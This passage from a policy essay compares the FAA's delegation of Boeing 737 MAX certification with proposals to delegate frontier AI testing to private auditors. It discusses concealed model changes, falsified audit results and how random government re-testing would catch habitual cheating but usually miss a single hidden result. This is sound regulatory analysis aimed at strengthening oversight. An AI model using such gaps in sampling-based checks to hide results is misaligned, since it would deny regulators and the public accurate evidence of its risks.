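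A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS, and that the FAA did not know enough about the system to judge it. A House committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, and none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

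Delegation doesn't fully explain what went wrong with the MAX. After the first crash, the FAA's own staff estimated that without a fix the plane might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department reviewed the certification and supported keeping delegation.

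Congress also kept this delegation, but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit and assign them an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with unit members face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features, including the novel ones for which it writes special conditions, until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will react. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against unit members.

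### Delegation to private AI auditors

The argument for delegating testing to companies is that they have the staff and the access. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. The gap between regulator and industry is probably wider in AI, where most researchers able to test a frontier model already work for a developer. Hatheway writes that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and hire nearly 70% of new AI PhDs.

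Some of the government's disadvantage in testing results from policy. Ordinary federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, but Congress lets the SEC and the banking regulators pay more, and it could do the same here. AISI, a government body, produced much of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. A statute can also require developers to give government testers access. The argument for delegation is therefore strong for the next few years and for routine tests, but it does not justify a permanent shortage of government testers.

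An IVO is more independent than Boeing's unit was, since its staff do not work for the developer. But FRONTIER delegates more in another respect, because Boeing's employees checked designs against detailed federal rules, while an IVO would propose its own methods and then apply a broad test of benefits against risks. MONITOR's regulator would make the final decision, but if it had no testers, it would approve models on the auditor's word, as the FAA approved most of the MAX on Boeing's.

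An AI developer can change a model after its first tests, as Boeing changed MCAS. Auditors need to know about every change that could affect an earlier result, and the penalty for hiding one should fall on the managers who hid it. The company's own testers also need to be able to contact the government directly.

Government testers could then repeat a sample of the private results. If they repeated a random tenth, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20 results falsified by a developer or auditor, but only a 10% chance of catching a single false result. They would therefore be likely to detect habitual cheating but would usually miss a single concealed test, like the ten-second simulator run. For a model near a threshold, where one result can decide the release, the agency needs enough staff and computing power to run the test itself.
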